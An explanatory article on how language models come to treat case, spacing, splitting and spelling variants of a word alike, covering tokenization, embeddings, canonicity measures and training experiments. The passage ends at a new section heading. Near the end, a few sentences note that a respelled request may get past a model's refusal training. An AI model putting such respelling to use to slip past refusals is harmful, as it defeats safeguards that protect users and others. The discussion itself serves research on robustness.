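# How language models learn to treat surface variants of a word as the same word

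## Why one word reaches a model in many forms

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, computes with numbers, so a tokenizer must first convert text into numbers. It cuts the text into pieces, called tokens, from a fixed list, called the vocabulary, and passes on each token's position in that list. Details that a reader barely notices, such as a capital letter or the space before a word, can change which tokens the tokenizer produces, so one word can reach a model as many different sequences of numbers.

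The usual example is "strawberry". *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists how the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4 splits sixteen written forms of the word, which differ in capitalization, leading space and attached punctuation (a bracket, comma or hyphen). Together, these forms use 22 distinct tokens. Plain "strawberry" becomes "str", "aw" and "berry". Capitalizing the word changes the first token to "Str" and leaves the other two the same. With an opening bracket in front, the first token is "(str". The all-capitals form splits in different places, ending in "B" and "ERRY", and shares no tokens with the lower-case form. More common words can appear in the vocabulary many times, as "apple" does eleven times.

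### How a tokenizer gets its vocabulary

Anthropic's *Tokens*, a short lesson for users of Claude, explains why tokenizers use pieces of words by splitting "The tokenizer rocks." in three ways. Using one token per character produces 20 tokens, which makes every text long and slow to process. Using one token per word gives 4, including the full stop, but the vocabulary then needs an entry for every rare word anyone might type. Using medium-sized pieces gives 5: "The", " token", "izer", " rocks" and the full stop.

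A common way to find good pieces is byte-pair encoding, an old compression method that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted to splitting words. It starts with single characters as symbols, counts how often each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs in a large body of text, and merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol. It repeats these counts and merges until the vocabulary is as large as its designers want. The final vocabulary contains the starting characters plus one entry for each merge.

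As a toy example, suppose the text contains " now" with its space 60 times, "now" without one 10 times, "Now" 25 times, and nothing else. The pair "o" + "w" is the most frequent, at 95 occurrences, so "ow" becomes the first new entry. The next merges are "n" + "ow" (70 occurrences), which makes "now", then the space + "now" (60), which makes " now", and finally "N" + "ow" (25), which makes "Now". If the single characters are numbered 0 to 255, "now" gets 257, " now" gets 258 and "Now" gets 259. In a real vocabulary, thousands of other merges come in between, so the numbers are far apart. The merges depend only on counts, and no step compares "n" with "N". The tokenizer's list of merges shows that " now" contains "now", but the model receives only the numbers, not the list.

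An earlier version of OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them* listed the token numbers as 2266 for " red", 2297 for " Red" and 7738 for "Red". Cook (2025), in *The difference between tokens and words*, gives 1917 for " world" and 10343 for "World". Frequent pieces tend to get low numbers, but the numbers carry no information about meaning. Anthropic points out that tokens 9906 and 9907 are merely next to each other in a list. Another tokenizer would number everything differently, and a model works only with the tokenizer it trained on.

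Once its vocabulary is built, the tokenizer applies its merges to new text in the order it learned them, so it always splits a given text the same way. This default split is called the canonical tokenization. Many tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, which saves a token per word but stores many words twice, once with the space and once without. *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (Land and Meister, 2026) gives the example of "to be or not to be", where GPT-4's tokenizer uses one token for the first "to" and another for the second.

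### The kinds of variant

Surface variants are different written or tokenized forms of the same word. Most tokenizers are lossless, meaning the exact text can be rebuilt from the tokens, so any change to the text changes the tokens. A vocabulary also usually allows several ways to split the same string into tokens, and the tokenizer picks one of them.

| Kind of variant | Example | Does the text change? | Do the tokens change? |
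|---|---|---|---|
| Casing | now, Now, NOW | yes | yes |
| Leading space | "to" after a space or after a quotation mark | only the character before the word | yes |
| Inserted spaces | n o w | yes | yes |
| Alternative split | schematics as "schema" + "tics" | no | yes |
| Misspelling | dicionary | yes | yes |
| Look-alike or invisible character | a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a" | yes, though a reader sees no difference | yes |
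| Other script | an English name in Arabic letters | yes | yes |

The "yes" in the last column has exceptions, because some tokenizers standardize the text before splitting it. The "uncased" version of BERT, an older Google model, puts everything in lower case, so "Now" and "now" become the same token. Without this step, variants differ in how much of the original token sequence they keep.

*Attention is Case-Sensitive* (Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) defines a casing variant as text that matches the original character for character once both are in lower case. Both "NOW" and the alternating-case "nOw" are therefore variants of "now". The definition doesn't consider tokens. Changing the case of "strawberry", for example, can change one of its tokens or all of them.

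Leading spaces are unusual because writers don't choose them. A word after a quotation mark or a line break lacks the space it would have in mid-sentence, and this changes its tokens. *What do tokens know about their characters* (Kaushal and Mahowald, 2022) lists GPT tokenizations in which " dictionary" is a single token, while "dictionary" without the space splits into "d" and "ictionary". Spaces inside a word disrupt its tokenization more, and can split it into single letters.

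Alternative splits are the only kind of variant that leaves the text unchanged. The tokenizer of GPT-J, an open model from 2021, splits "schematics" into "sche", "mat" and "ics". Its vocabulary also allows "schema" + "tics" or "schematic" + "s", but not "schemati" + "cs", because it has no entry for "schemati". A person typing into a chat window cannot produce these alternatives, because the tokenizer returns its default split. Researchers produce them by choosing the token numbers directly. This is useful because the text is identical, so any change in the model's behaviour must come from the split.

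Misspellings also change where a word is split. "Dicionary" becomes "d", "icion" and "ary", and shares only "d" with the correct form. Together, five forms of this word (with and without the space, singular and plural, and this misspelling) use eight different tokens. Kaushal and Mahowald made a rough estimate for long words in a sample of the Pile, a large collection of training text. Counting all variant forms and misspellings, they expect a word like "dictionary" to have over 200 different tokenizations, many pairs of which share no token.

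A look-alike character or an invisible one, such as a zero-width space, interrupts a word's familiar sequence of letters, so the tokenizer splits the word into different pieces than usual. Uncommon characters can also take up two or three tokens each, according to the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series*.

A word in another script usually shares no tokens with its Latin form, and how many tokens the tokenizer splits it into depends on how many entries the vocabulary has for that script. *The Vocabulary Tax* (2026) gives the ratio of Thai to English tokens for many tokenizers. The ratio is 8.3 for GPT-2, from 2019, and about 1.5 for Google's Gemma 3 and 4, so the difference in token counts between the two scripts has become much smaller.

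### How much of a vocabulary consists of near duplicates

Near duplicates are vocabulary entries that differ only in casing, a space or a small ending. In *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) measured how much a vocabulary shrinks when entries that differ only in spaces, capitals or a plural "s" are merged. For models from 2023 and early 2024, the reduction ranged from 35% (Llama 1 and 2) to 46% (Claude 2.1). GPT-4's vocabulary shrinks by 43%, or by 19% if only spaces are ignored, 24% if only capitals are and 9% if only plurals are.

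A newer count, from August 2026, covers a vocabulary of 34,685 entries that Land and Meister built themselves from English text. For 25.3% of entries, the vocabulary has another entry that differs only by a leading space, and for 37.4% it has one that differs only by capitals. These figures look higher than the older ones partly because the newer count includes both entries in each pair. Merging the pairs that differ by a space would shrink this vocabulary by about 13%, somewhat less than Schäfer and colleagues found for GPT-4.

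Neither count covers the vocabularies of the latest models, which are much larger. *The Vocabulary Tax* lists 32,000 entries for Llama 2 and 128,256 for Llama 3, and OpenAI's vocabulary grew from about 100,000 to 200,000. According to *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to GPT-5 share one tokenizer, so the splits of "strawberry" above come from an older one that OpenAI has since replaced. A larger vocabulary probably does not reduce the share of duplicates. When Land and Meister increased the number of learned entries from roughly 33,000 to 64,000 on the same mixture of English and Korean, the share with a space twin rose slightly, from 35.3% to 37.0%.

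These rates only loosely measure how often one *word* has several entries. They overstate it because many entries are fragments. The token " he" is a pronoun, while "he" without the space also appears inside "breathe". Schäfer and colleagues inspected 100 random space pairs by hand and found closely similar meanings in 53. About half of the rest were clearly different, and the others were fragments too short to judge. But the rates also miss cases, since a word that is whole in one form and split in the other has no matching entry in the vocabulary. Land and Meister found 5,178 such words in GPT-4's tokenizer. They also found that GPT-4's vocabulary has 3,784 of the 10,000 most frequent English words as whole tokens, in 4.2 forms each on average, and 771 of them in all six forms (three casings, each with and without a space).

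A tokenizer could avoid some of this. Land and Meister tried a marker for word boundaries and separate codes for capitals, so that "ash", "Ash" and "ASH" can share an entry. The boundary marker removed all duplicates that differed only by a space. The codes for capitals did less, and 33.6% of entries still had a duplicate that differed only in capitalization, partly because frequent capitalized words still got their own entries. The codes follow examples that Anthropic published of its own tokenization in 2025. Anthropic has since changed its tokenizer, apparently with Claude Opus 4.7 (Willison, 2026), so those examples may not describe current Claude models.

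### What happens to the numbers inside a model

The model uses a token's number to look up a row in a large table. That row is the token's embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that often has 4,096 entries in open models. Before training, the rows are random, so "now" and "Now" are no more related to each other than either is to "teapot". The model has to learn any similarity between them during training, which takes data.

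The embedding then passes through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer reads the vector at every token position, computes something from it and adds the result back. The running total at a position is the residual stream. Writing $x_l$ for the vector that enters layer $l$, one layer amounts to

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + a_l + m_l$$

where $a_l$ comes from the layer's attention heads, $m_l$ comes from its MLP, and $x_0$ is the embedding. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) illustrates the effect with "bank", which starts from the same embedding in a sentence about a river and in one about a deposit. By the end of processing the two vectors are very different, because the layers have added information from the surrounding words.

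Attention heads bring in that information by copying it from earlier token positions to the current one. No other part of the model moves information between positions. A word split into three tokens occupies three positions, so the model needs attention heads to combine them. Heads differ in what they copy. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) worked with two types in Llama-2-7b: concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a word, and token induction heads, which copy the literal token.

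The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a "feedforward network") transforms the vector at each position without using the vectors at other positions. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) had models put words into upper case, among other tasks. They found that a key part of the mechanism is a simple addition to the vector, typically made by the MLPs. So, at least in that setting, a word and its capitalized form differ by a nearly fixed step in some direction.

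To compare two such vectors, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the two lengths:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In many models even unrelated words score above 0, so the score for two variants means little unless it is compared with the score for two random words.

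A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether information can be read from a vector. It compares a weighted sum of the vector's entries with a threshold, and researchers train it on examples while the model stays fixed. Kaushal and Mahowald used a slightly stronger probe, a small MLP, to test whether a token's embedding encodes which letters the token contains. For GPT-J, the probe reached an F1 score (a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms) of 93.7 out of 100, compared with 48.4 for random embeddings. The embeddings therefore contain information about spelling, but a probe cannot show whether the model uses it.

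Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in a particular internal vector. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, say a sentence with a word as one token and the same sentence with the word split into several, and saves the internal vectors. The researcher then repeats one run but replaces a single vector, at a chosen layer and position, with its counterpart from the other run. If the output shifts towards that of the other run, the vector at that layer and position carries information that the model uses.

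A model develops most of this machinery while learning to predict the next token in huge amounts of text. The resulting base model may answer a question or continue with more questions, as a web page might. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests, so refusal is a behaviour learned on top of existing word representations. This further training leaves the tokenizer unchanged, apart from a few special tokens that mark whose turn it is, so the finished assistant receives a variant as the same tokens the base model would have received.

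## What it means for a model to treat variants as one word

In computing, to canonicalize data is to convert its possible representations into one standard form. For example, programs canonicalize file paths so that two ways of writing the same location compare as equal. People who work on language models use "canonicalize" and related terms for three operations that happen at different points between the typed text and the model's answer.

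### Rewriting, splitting and merging

A program can rewrite text before the model receives it. For example, the lower-casing in uncased BERT removes the difference between "Polish" and "polish". The program can also record what it changed. *Naver Labs Europe's Systems for the WMT19 Machine Translation Robustness Task* (2019) describes a translation system that lower-cases text but adds a marker token after each capitalized piece, so "MacDonalds" becomes "mac", a marker, "donalds" and another marker. According to *Multi hash embeddings in spaCy* (2022), the language-processing library spaCy stores a lower-case form of each word together with its "shape". In a shape, "X" stands for a capital and "x" for a small letter, with long runs cut to four, so "Polish" has the shape "Xxxxx" and "polish" has "xxxx".

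The tokenizer performs a different operation when it picks the default split. Let $\mathcal{T}(x)$ be the set of all token sequences that spell out a text $x$, and let $t_c$ be the default, or canonical, one. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) calls all the others non-canonical. "Advanced" has eight letters and seven places to cut, so it has $2^7 = 128$ possible splits, less those with a piece that the vocabulary lacks. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) counts 78 splits for "Hello, world", with a model's probability heavily concentrated on the canonical one. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) uses "canonicality" for a token sequence's property of being the default split. The similar term "canonicity", defined below, refers to a measurement of a model's internal state.

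Neither operation explains how a model comes to treat "now" and "Now" alike when they arrive as different tokens. The model has to merge them internally, by producing similar vectors from different inputs. From here on, canonicalization means this internal merging. The model learns it in training, and can merge some pairs of variants better than others.

### A shared part and a record of the form

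Write $h(w,f)$ for a model's internal vector for word $w$ in written form $f$. One way to describe successful merging is as a sum:

$$h(w,f) = c_w + s_f + r_{w,f}$$

Here $c_w$ is the part that all forms of the word share, $s_f$ represents the form (such as an initial capital), and $r_{w,f}$ is what is specific to this word in this form. A model treats variants as one word to the extent that they share $c_w$ and the model uses it wherever the word's meaning matters.

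For capitals, the sum is a decent approximation, though real vectors need not divide up so neatly. In *Vocab Diet*, Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz (2025) averaged the differences between paired embeddings, such as those of "Walk" and "walk", to get a single "capitalization" vector, which they then added to the embeddings of lower-case words. To test whether Llama 3 8B would treat the sums as capitalized words, they inserted each sum into a prompt that gets a model to put a vector into words. The model produced the intended capitalized word for 80% of about 6,000 words. When they first passed the sums through the early layers, the figure rose to 89%, counting a word as correct if any of the first ten layers gave the right answer. They used the same vector for every word, so $r_{w,f}$ can't matter much for most of them. The method also worked for 72% of about 8,400 words whose capitalized form has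 no token of its own, so the model had never received that form as a single vector in training.

In the published version, Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz (2026) replaced vocabulary entries with such sums, for word endings as well as capitals. This freed 10–40% of the entries with little effect on performance. So models can work with a base word plus a record of its form, at least when researchers supply the two parts and train small additional modules to handle them.

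An older model, *UniCase* (Powalski and Stanisławek, 2020), has the division built in, since each token's embedding is the sum of a vector for the lower-case word and a vector for its casing. The paper compares it with a RoBERTa model (a relative of BERT) that has a separate embedding for each cased token. Putting all the text in capitals lowered UniCase's average score on a set of language-understanding tasks by 0.2 points and RoBERTa's by 5.7. Some of RoBERTa's drop probably comes from its tokenizer, which splits capitalized words into many pieces.

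### Why complete merging would be an error

Complete merging would mean that $s_f$ and $r_{w,f}$ are zero, so that later layers cannot distinguish the variants. This would be bad for words whose meaning changes with capitalization. "Polish" is a nationality, and "polish" is a substance for shining shoes. "They sent it to us" and "They sent it to US" have different recipients. English has dozens of such pairs, among them "March" and "march", and German, which capitalizes all nouns, has many more ("Morgen" is a morning, "morgen" is tomorrow). For these words $r_{w,f}$ has to be large. But a model cannot rely on the capital alone. In "Polish the table first", the word is a verb, capitalized because it starts the sentence, so the model has to keep the capital as one clue and weigh it against the context.

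In code, the difference between variants matters even when their meanings are nearly the same. Python treats `user` and `User` as unrelated names, and programmers often use both in one line, the first for a particular user and the second for the general type, so a model that confused them would write programs that crash. Rabe and colleagues discuss the many entries for "apple" and make the general point that variants need different tokens so that the model can distinguish them.

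To copy text exactly, a model also needs a record of each word's surface form. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) removed part of the models' access to that record. They disabled the 32 attention heads most responsible for copying literal tokens by replacing their outputs with average values. When asked to repeat a sentence, Llama-2-7b paraphrased it, turning "in many cases" into "many times". Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop in a more compact style. The models could still copy the gist of a text using other heads that carry word meanings. A list of random tokens has no gist, and Llama-2-7b could no longer copy one.

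The same vector can hold information about both a word's meaning and its spelling. Feucht and colleagues transformed Llama-2-7b's internal vectors with the weights of its meaning-copying heads. The result of a sum such as Athens − Greece + China was then closest to Beijing, and such analogies were correct 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the untransformed vectors. With the weights of the token-copying heads, sums about spelling worked better, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Form affects models in other ways too. Dillitzer and colleagues found that capitals alone change how much attention a passage receives.

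### Measuring how close two variants are

The simplest measure is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two variants, such as $\cos(e_{\text{now}}, e_{\text{Now}})$. It only works if both variants are single tokens, and it describes the vectors before any layer has processed them. There is also a subtler problem. Suppose that $c_w$ and $s_f$ are at right angles, that $s_f$ is half as long as $c_w$, and that the lower-case form is just $c_w$. Then the similarity between the two forms is

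$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.5^2}} \approx 0.89$$

even though the shared part is identical. A score below 1 is therefore no proof of a failure. For casing, a score of exactly 1 would be the failure.

Alternative splits don't have this problem. They leave the text unchanged, so the model should treat the split word exactly like the intact one. This makes them the cleanest test of merging.

One can compare a model's behaviour on the two inputs by looking at what it predicts next. Let $p_c(v)$ be the probability that the model gives to token $v$ after the intact word, and $p_s(v)$ the probability after the split word. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

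$$\mathrm{KL}(p_c \,\|\, p_s) = \sum_v p_c(v) \log \frac{p_c(v)}{p_s(v)}$$

The divergence is 0 if the two sets of predictions are identical, and it has no upper limit. If the intact word gives two continuations 50% each and the split word gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51 (with natural logarithms). Swapping the two sets of predictions gives 0.37, so the order matters. In the original order, the divergence is largest when the split makes the intact word's likely continuations improbable.

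*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) gives the example of "advanced", which is a single token in Llama-2-7B. When the word is split as "ad|vanced", the model makes nearly the same predictions as for the intact word, with a KL divergence of 0.05. It predicts "technology" or the beginning of "manufacturing". When the word is split as "advance|d", the model predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". Splitting the verb from its suffix therefore fails, probably because "d" can begin thousands of words, while "vanced" occurs in hardly any word besides "advanced".

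To measure the merging inside the model, Busigin and Pinter use canonicity. They take the residual stream at the last token of the split word, and compare it with the residual stream for the intact word in the same layer:

$$\text{canonicity}(t) = \cos\!\left(h^{(n-2)}_{\text{last}}(t),\; h^{(n-2)}(t_c)\right)$$

Here $t$ is the split, $t_c$ is the word's usual single token, and $n$ is the number of layers. Layers are numbered from 0, so for Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, the vector is the output of layer 30, the second to last. By then the model has mostly finished processing the word, but the final layer has not yet changed the vector to predict the next token.

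Here are the best and worst splits they report for three words:

| Input | Canonicity | KL | Likeliest next tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| shown | | | in, on, below |
| sh\|own | 0.96 | 0.06 | in, on, below |
| show\|n | 0.29 | 4.51 | ights, roll, eth |
| median | | | household, income, sal |
| med\|ian | 0.92 | 0.31 | et, income, of |
| media\|n | 0.26 | 5.85 | ation, in, ama |
| gender | | | comma, and, equality |
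| g\|ender | 0.98 | 0.05 | comma, hyphen, equality |
| ge\|nder | 0.36 | 3.85 | 8, k, hyphen |

These words are among those with the largest gaps between splits, so they are extreme cases. In "show|n" and "media|n", the last letter again seems to start a new word ("nights", "nation"). That explanation doesn't fit "ge|nder", where the predictions look like noise.

Busigin and Pinter tested whether canonicity, a geometric score, tracks the model's behavior across all two-token splits of Llama-2-7B's single-token words. In the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity (0.97 on average), the model's first choice for the next token matched its first choice after the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth (0.65 on average). The average KL divergence was 0.09 in the top fifth and 1.86 in the bottom fifth. Over all splits, the rank correlation between canonicity and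 KL divergence was −0.86, stronger than at any other layer. The same layer was also the best or very nearly the best for measuring canonicity in eleven other models.

They also tested the link with activation patching, replacing one early-layer vector in a badly merged split, such as "err|or", with one from a well-merged split, such as "po|or". This moved the model's internal state towards that of "poor". The model's top prediction then matched the one for the well-merged word in 27.6% of cases, up from 3.5% before patching. When the replacement came from an unrelated word, the figure was 3.9%.

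*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) uses a related measure, the distance between the two vectors after scaling both to length 1. This distance equals $\sqrt{2 - 2\cos}$, so both measures rank any set of splits in the same order of similarity. A canonicity of 0.97 corresponds to a distance of 0.24, and 0.65 to 0.84.

Canonicity compares whole states, and it takes one word at a time. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, instead score an entire text that the model received letter by letter. At each letter, they compare the model's internal vector with every row of the embedding table and list the five tokens that fit best. If $T$ is the set of tokens in the text's default split, and $P$ is the set of all tokens listed at any letter, the word recovery score for that layer is

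$$R = \frac{|T \cap P|}{|T|}$$

"What is natural gas?" has five default tokens, counting the question mark. If the lists contain all of them except "natural", $R$ is 4/5. Each token counts once, no matter how often it appears in the text.

### Where the measures mislead

For canonicity, the right answer is the model's own state for the intact word. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that a split word could end up in a different state that works just as well and still get a low score. Some of the 24% of matches in the bottom fifth may be such cases, but others are probably luck, since "the" or a comma is a good guess after many words. A high score doesn't guarantee a match either. "Med|ian" scores 0.92, but the model's top prediction after it is "et", not "household".

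Low scores are also worse than they look, because even the wrong word scores well above 0. In pairs like "err|or" and "po|or", the state for the badly merged split, "err|or", has a similarity of about 0.43 with the other word, "poor", and only 0.48 with "error" itself. A canonicity just under 0.5 may therefore mean that the model has recovered almost nothing of the word.

The measure also needs a single-token reference, so it cannot score the rare words, technical terms and names that the tokenizer always splits, which are probably the words for which merging matters most. One can compute the same cosine for words in capitals, but a perfect match is the wrong goal there, whether measured by cosine or KL divergence. More capitals are likely after "NOW" than after "now", so a good model should make somewhat different predictions in the two cases. Results on casing are harder to interpret than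 results on splits because it is hard to say how different those predictions should be.

The recovery score can be too high because it ignores where in the text a token appears. "What is natural gas?" has 17 characters without its spaces, so $P$ can contain up to 85 tokens, and "gas" would count even if it appeared only in the list for a letter of "natural". Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis with each token restricted to its own letters and reached the same main conclusions. One-character tokens such as the question mark can also raise the score, since they are already in the input and should count almost automatically. But the score can also be too low, because it counts a word only if the internal vector resembles that word's embedding, and the model may store the word in some other way. This may partly explain why Qwen2.5-7B has lower peak scores than Llama-3.2-3B but does far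 better on letter-by-letter questions.

### Information that a model has but does not use

None of the internal measures, including linear probes, can show that the model uses what they find. For example, a probe can find information left over from earlier processing that no later step reads (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), probes have recovered the correct answer from a model's internal vectors even when the model's output was made up.

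A probe can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) discusses control experiments in which researchers gave words arbitrary labels and trained probes to predict them. The probes often did well, because the vectors identify the words and the probe can learn which label goes with which word. A linear probe can also fail when the information is present but stored in a more complicated way. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that people often take failure to mean that the information is absent.

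If a respelled request gets past a model's refusal training, the model may have failed to recover the word. Or it may represent the word in a way a probe can read, but whatever triggers refusals doesn't respond to it. Better merging of variants would help in the first case but might not in the second.

To show use, researchers have to change the information and see whether the behaviour changes. *Amnesic Probing* does this by removing a property from the vectors and measuring the effect on the model's main task. Yang and colleagues apply the same idea to recovered words. For a word's token $t$, with output embedding $w_t$ (the vector the model uses to score $t$ as a possible next token), they change the internal vector $h$ at each of the word's letters:

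$$h \leftarrow h - \langle h, w_t \rangle\, w_t$$

If $w_t$ has length 1, this removes exactly the part of $h$ that points in the word's direction. The removal starts at a chosen layer and repeats in every later layer.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the result depends heavily on the layer where the researchers start removing words. Only about a quarter of the words are recoverable in the early layers, but removing them from those layers onward makes the model much worse at answering questions. Most of the words are recoverable in later layers, but starting the removal there hardly affects its accuracy. A higher recovery score therefore doesn't mean that the model depends more on the words in that layer. A drop in accuracy is good evidence that the model was using what the researchers removed, but the lack of a drop is weaker evidence that it wasn't using the word, because the word could survive in some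 direction other than $w_t$.

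## How training makes the variants of a word alike

The embeddings of "now" and "Now" become similar because the two forms occur in similar contexts, even though the training text has no labels that mark them as the same word. The embeddings of "Monday" and "Tuesday" become similar for the same reason.

### Why shared contexts pull vectors together

During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token. After each batch of predictions, the training program makes a gradient update, which is a slight change to the numbers in the model that would have made the correct tokens more probable.

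The effect is easiest to write down for the output embeddings, which the model uses to score possible next tokens. Suppose that the text so far has produced the final vector $h$, that the correct next token is $t$, and that the model gave it probability $p_t$. In the simplest form of training, the update is

$$w_t \leftarrow w_t + \eta\,(1 - p_t)\,h$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The output embeddings of all other tokens move a little in the opposite direction. Over time, a token's output embedding moves towards the contexts that come before the token. Two tokens that follow the same contexts equally often get the same updates on average, and their different starting points matter less and less.

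Training adjusts a token's input embedding according to the text that follows it. The row for "now" changes only when "now" appears in the text, and it moves in the direction that would have improved the predictions of later tokens. Both "now" and "Now" often come before "that", "we" and "it", so their rows get similar updates. The text before them is less similar, because "Now" mostly follows a full stop. In models with separate input and output tables, such pairs are therefore likely to be closer in the input table than in the output table.

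This process is slow for rare forms. Each form has its own row, which is trained on that form's occurrences. As Land and Meister point out, the rarer form of a common word can therefore get as few updates as a rare string.

### An experiment with perfect duplicates

Real variants always differ a little in how people use them, which makes it hard to measure how well a model generalizes from one to the other. Schäfer and colleagues avoided this problem by creating artificial variants that did not differ. They duplicated every token in a vocabulary of 16,000. Each time a token occurred in the training text, the model received one of its two copies, chosen at random with equal probability. The copies therefore had the same meaning and occurred in the same contexts, but the model had to learn this from the training text.

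The models were small GPT-2-style networks with 12 layers, trained on 1.2 billion tokens from books. The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. No model can predict which of the two copies a coin flip will pick, so the researchers added the copies' probabilities together before scoring.

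The model with the doubled vocabulary reached a perplexity of 22.7, compared with 21.9 for an ordinary model. An ordinary model trained on only 85% of the text did about as well, at 22.6, so doubling the vocabulary meant the model needed about 17% more data. With 50% of the text, an ordinary model reached only 25.3. Each copy appeared half as often as the original token, so a model that learned about every copy separately would probably have done about that badly. Most of what the model learned about one copy must have carried over to the other. The percentage of extra data needed was about the same with up to three times as much training data, and in a model three times larger.

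The cosine similarity between the input embeddings of the two copies averaged about 0.8 and was higher for frequent tokens. This fits the account above, in which the two rows start at random points and move closer with each update. The effect doesn't require a large network, since word2vec, a much simpler method that learns word vectors from neighbouring words, produced even more similar duplicates when trained on the same data.

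To test whether new skills carry over from one copy to the other, they then fine-tuned the model on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks, using only one copy of each token and keeping the embeddings fixed. Its accuracy was 0.71 both on inputs made of the copies used in fine-tuning and on inputs made of the other copies, compared with 0.72 for an ordinary model. An average similarity of 0.8 was therefore close enough for the later layers to treat the two copies alike.

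Refusal training is a kind of fine-tuning, so refusals might also carry over between variants of a word, although perfect duplicates are the best possible case for such transfer.

To see why duplication makes the model worse, the researchers duplicated only half of the vocabulary. The model became worse at predicting the duplicated tokens, especially rare ones, whose output embeddings had received few updates. It also became worse at predicting tokens without a duplicate, but by about a third less. Duplicates among the preceding 16 or so tokens seemed to make predictions worse, while duplicates further back made no clear difference.

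The extra training data needed grew roughly in proportion to the share of tokens that had a copy. Near duplicates make up around 40% of the entries in real vocabularies, and Schäfer and colleagues estimate that generalizing perfectly between variants would reduce the training data needed by at most about 10%.

### What happens when researchers merge real variants

Schäfer and colleagues merged the real near duplicates in their vocabulary, so that "now" and "Now" became one token with one embedding. Predictions got worse, although removing duplicates should help if they are harmful. The table shows perplexities, which are comparable only within a row because the answers counted as equivalent differ between rows.

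| Difference ignored | Share of vocabulary merged | Variants kept separate | Variants merged | Merged, plus a marker vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces | 10% | 21.80 | 22.14 | 21.92 |
| Capitals | 12% | 21.50 | 21.87 | 21.45 |
| Plural "s" | 8% | 21.56 | 21.82 | 21.59 |
| All three | 29% | 20.99 | 22.08 | 21.15 |

Ignoring any one of these differences did as much harm as removing 5–10% of the training data, and ignoring all three did more. The last merge raised perplexity by 1.1, though it should have lowered it by about 0.2 if the variants had been perfect duplicates.

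Merging hurts because the form of a word helps to predict what comes next. After "Apple", the next word may well be "announced", while after "apple" it is more likely to be "pie". Put in terms of entropy, the average uncertainty of an ideal predictor,

$$H(\text{next} \mid \text{original text}) = H(\text{next} \mid \text{merged text}) - I$$

where "next" is the next token with its form ignored, and $I$ is the information about it that the forms of the earlier words provide. For the artificial duplicates, $I$ is zero, since a coin flip predicts nothing. For real variants it is above zero, so even a perfect model would do worse on the merged text.

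The last column of the table shows the results when the researchers restored some of this information by adding one extra vector to the embedding of every token that had lost its capital. They did the same for spaces and plurals. For capitals, this single vector made up for the whole loss. Most of the useful information in a capital therefore seems to be the same for every word. Reif and colleagues likewise found that one "capitalization" vector works for thousands of words. But the model with merged capitals and the extra vector was no better than the original, so sharing the embeddings brought no measurable benefit, perhaps because the remaining differences between words like "Apple" and "apple" cancelled it out.

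The embeddings of real near duplicates have an average cosine similarity of only about 0.4. If each of two vectors consists of a shared part of length 1 and a part of its own, of length $d$, at right angles to everything else, their similarity is $1/(1+d^2)$. A similarity of 0.8 gives $d = 0.5$, but 0.4 gives a $d$ of about 1.2, so the part that differs would be longer than the shared part. The average understates how similar real variants are, because many of the pairs aren't variants of the same word. Even so, the embedding table does only part of the merging, so the early layers probably have to do a lot of it.

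Schäfer and colleagues worked with small models and English text. Current models train on thousands of times more data, so their rare tokens get many more updates, which should reduce the accidental differences between variants but leave the useful ones.

### Learning a text from scrambled capitals

Fine-tuning is a more direct way to test whether learning carries over between casings. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) used three short texts that were probably too recent for the models to have seen, including part of a Google blog post about a quantum computing chip. They made up to 2,000 copies of each text and randomly flipped the case of the letters, producing strings like "THIS Is A stRing". They fine-tuned open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on these copies. Then they gave the models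 the first half of the original text and checked whether they continued with the second half.

The method generally worked, and larger models did better. In many configurations, including some with other kinds of scrambling, the output was over 90% similar to the original. So a model can learn a normally cased text from copies with scrambled capitals, even though the two versions can have completely different tokens.

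The scrambled copies contained some normally written words. If each letter has a 50% chance of flipping, a five-letter word keeps its usual form in about one copy in 32, or about 60 times in 2,000 copies. A whole sentence practically never does. The models must therefore have learned the order of the words mostly from altered forms. They could do this because they had already linked many of these forms during their original training, though the experiment doesn't show how.

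### How models learn spelling

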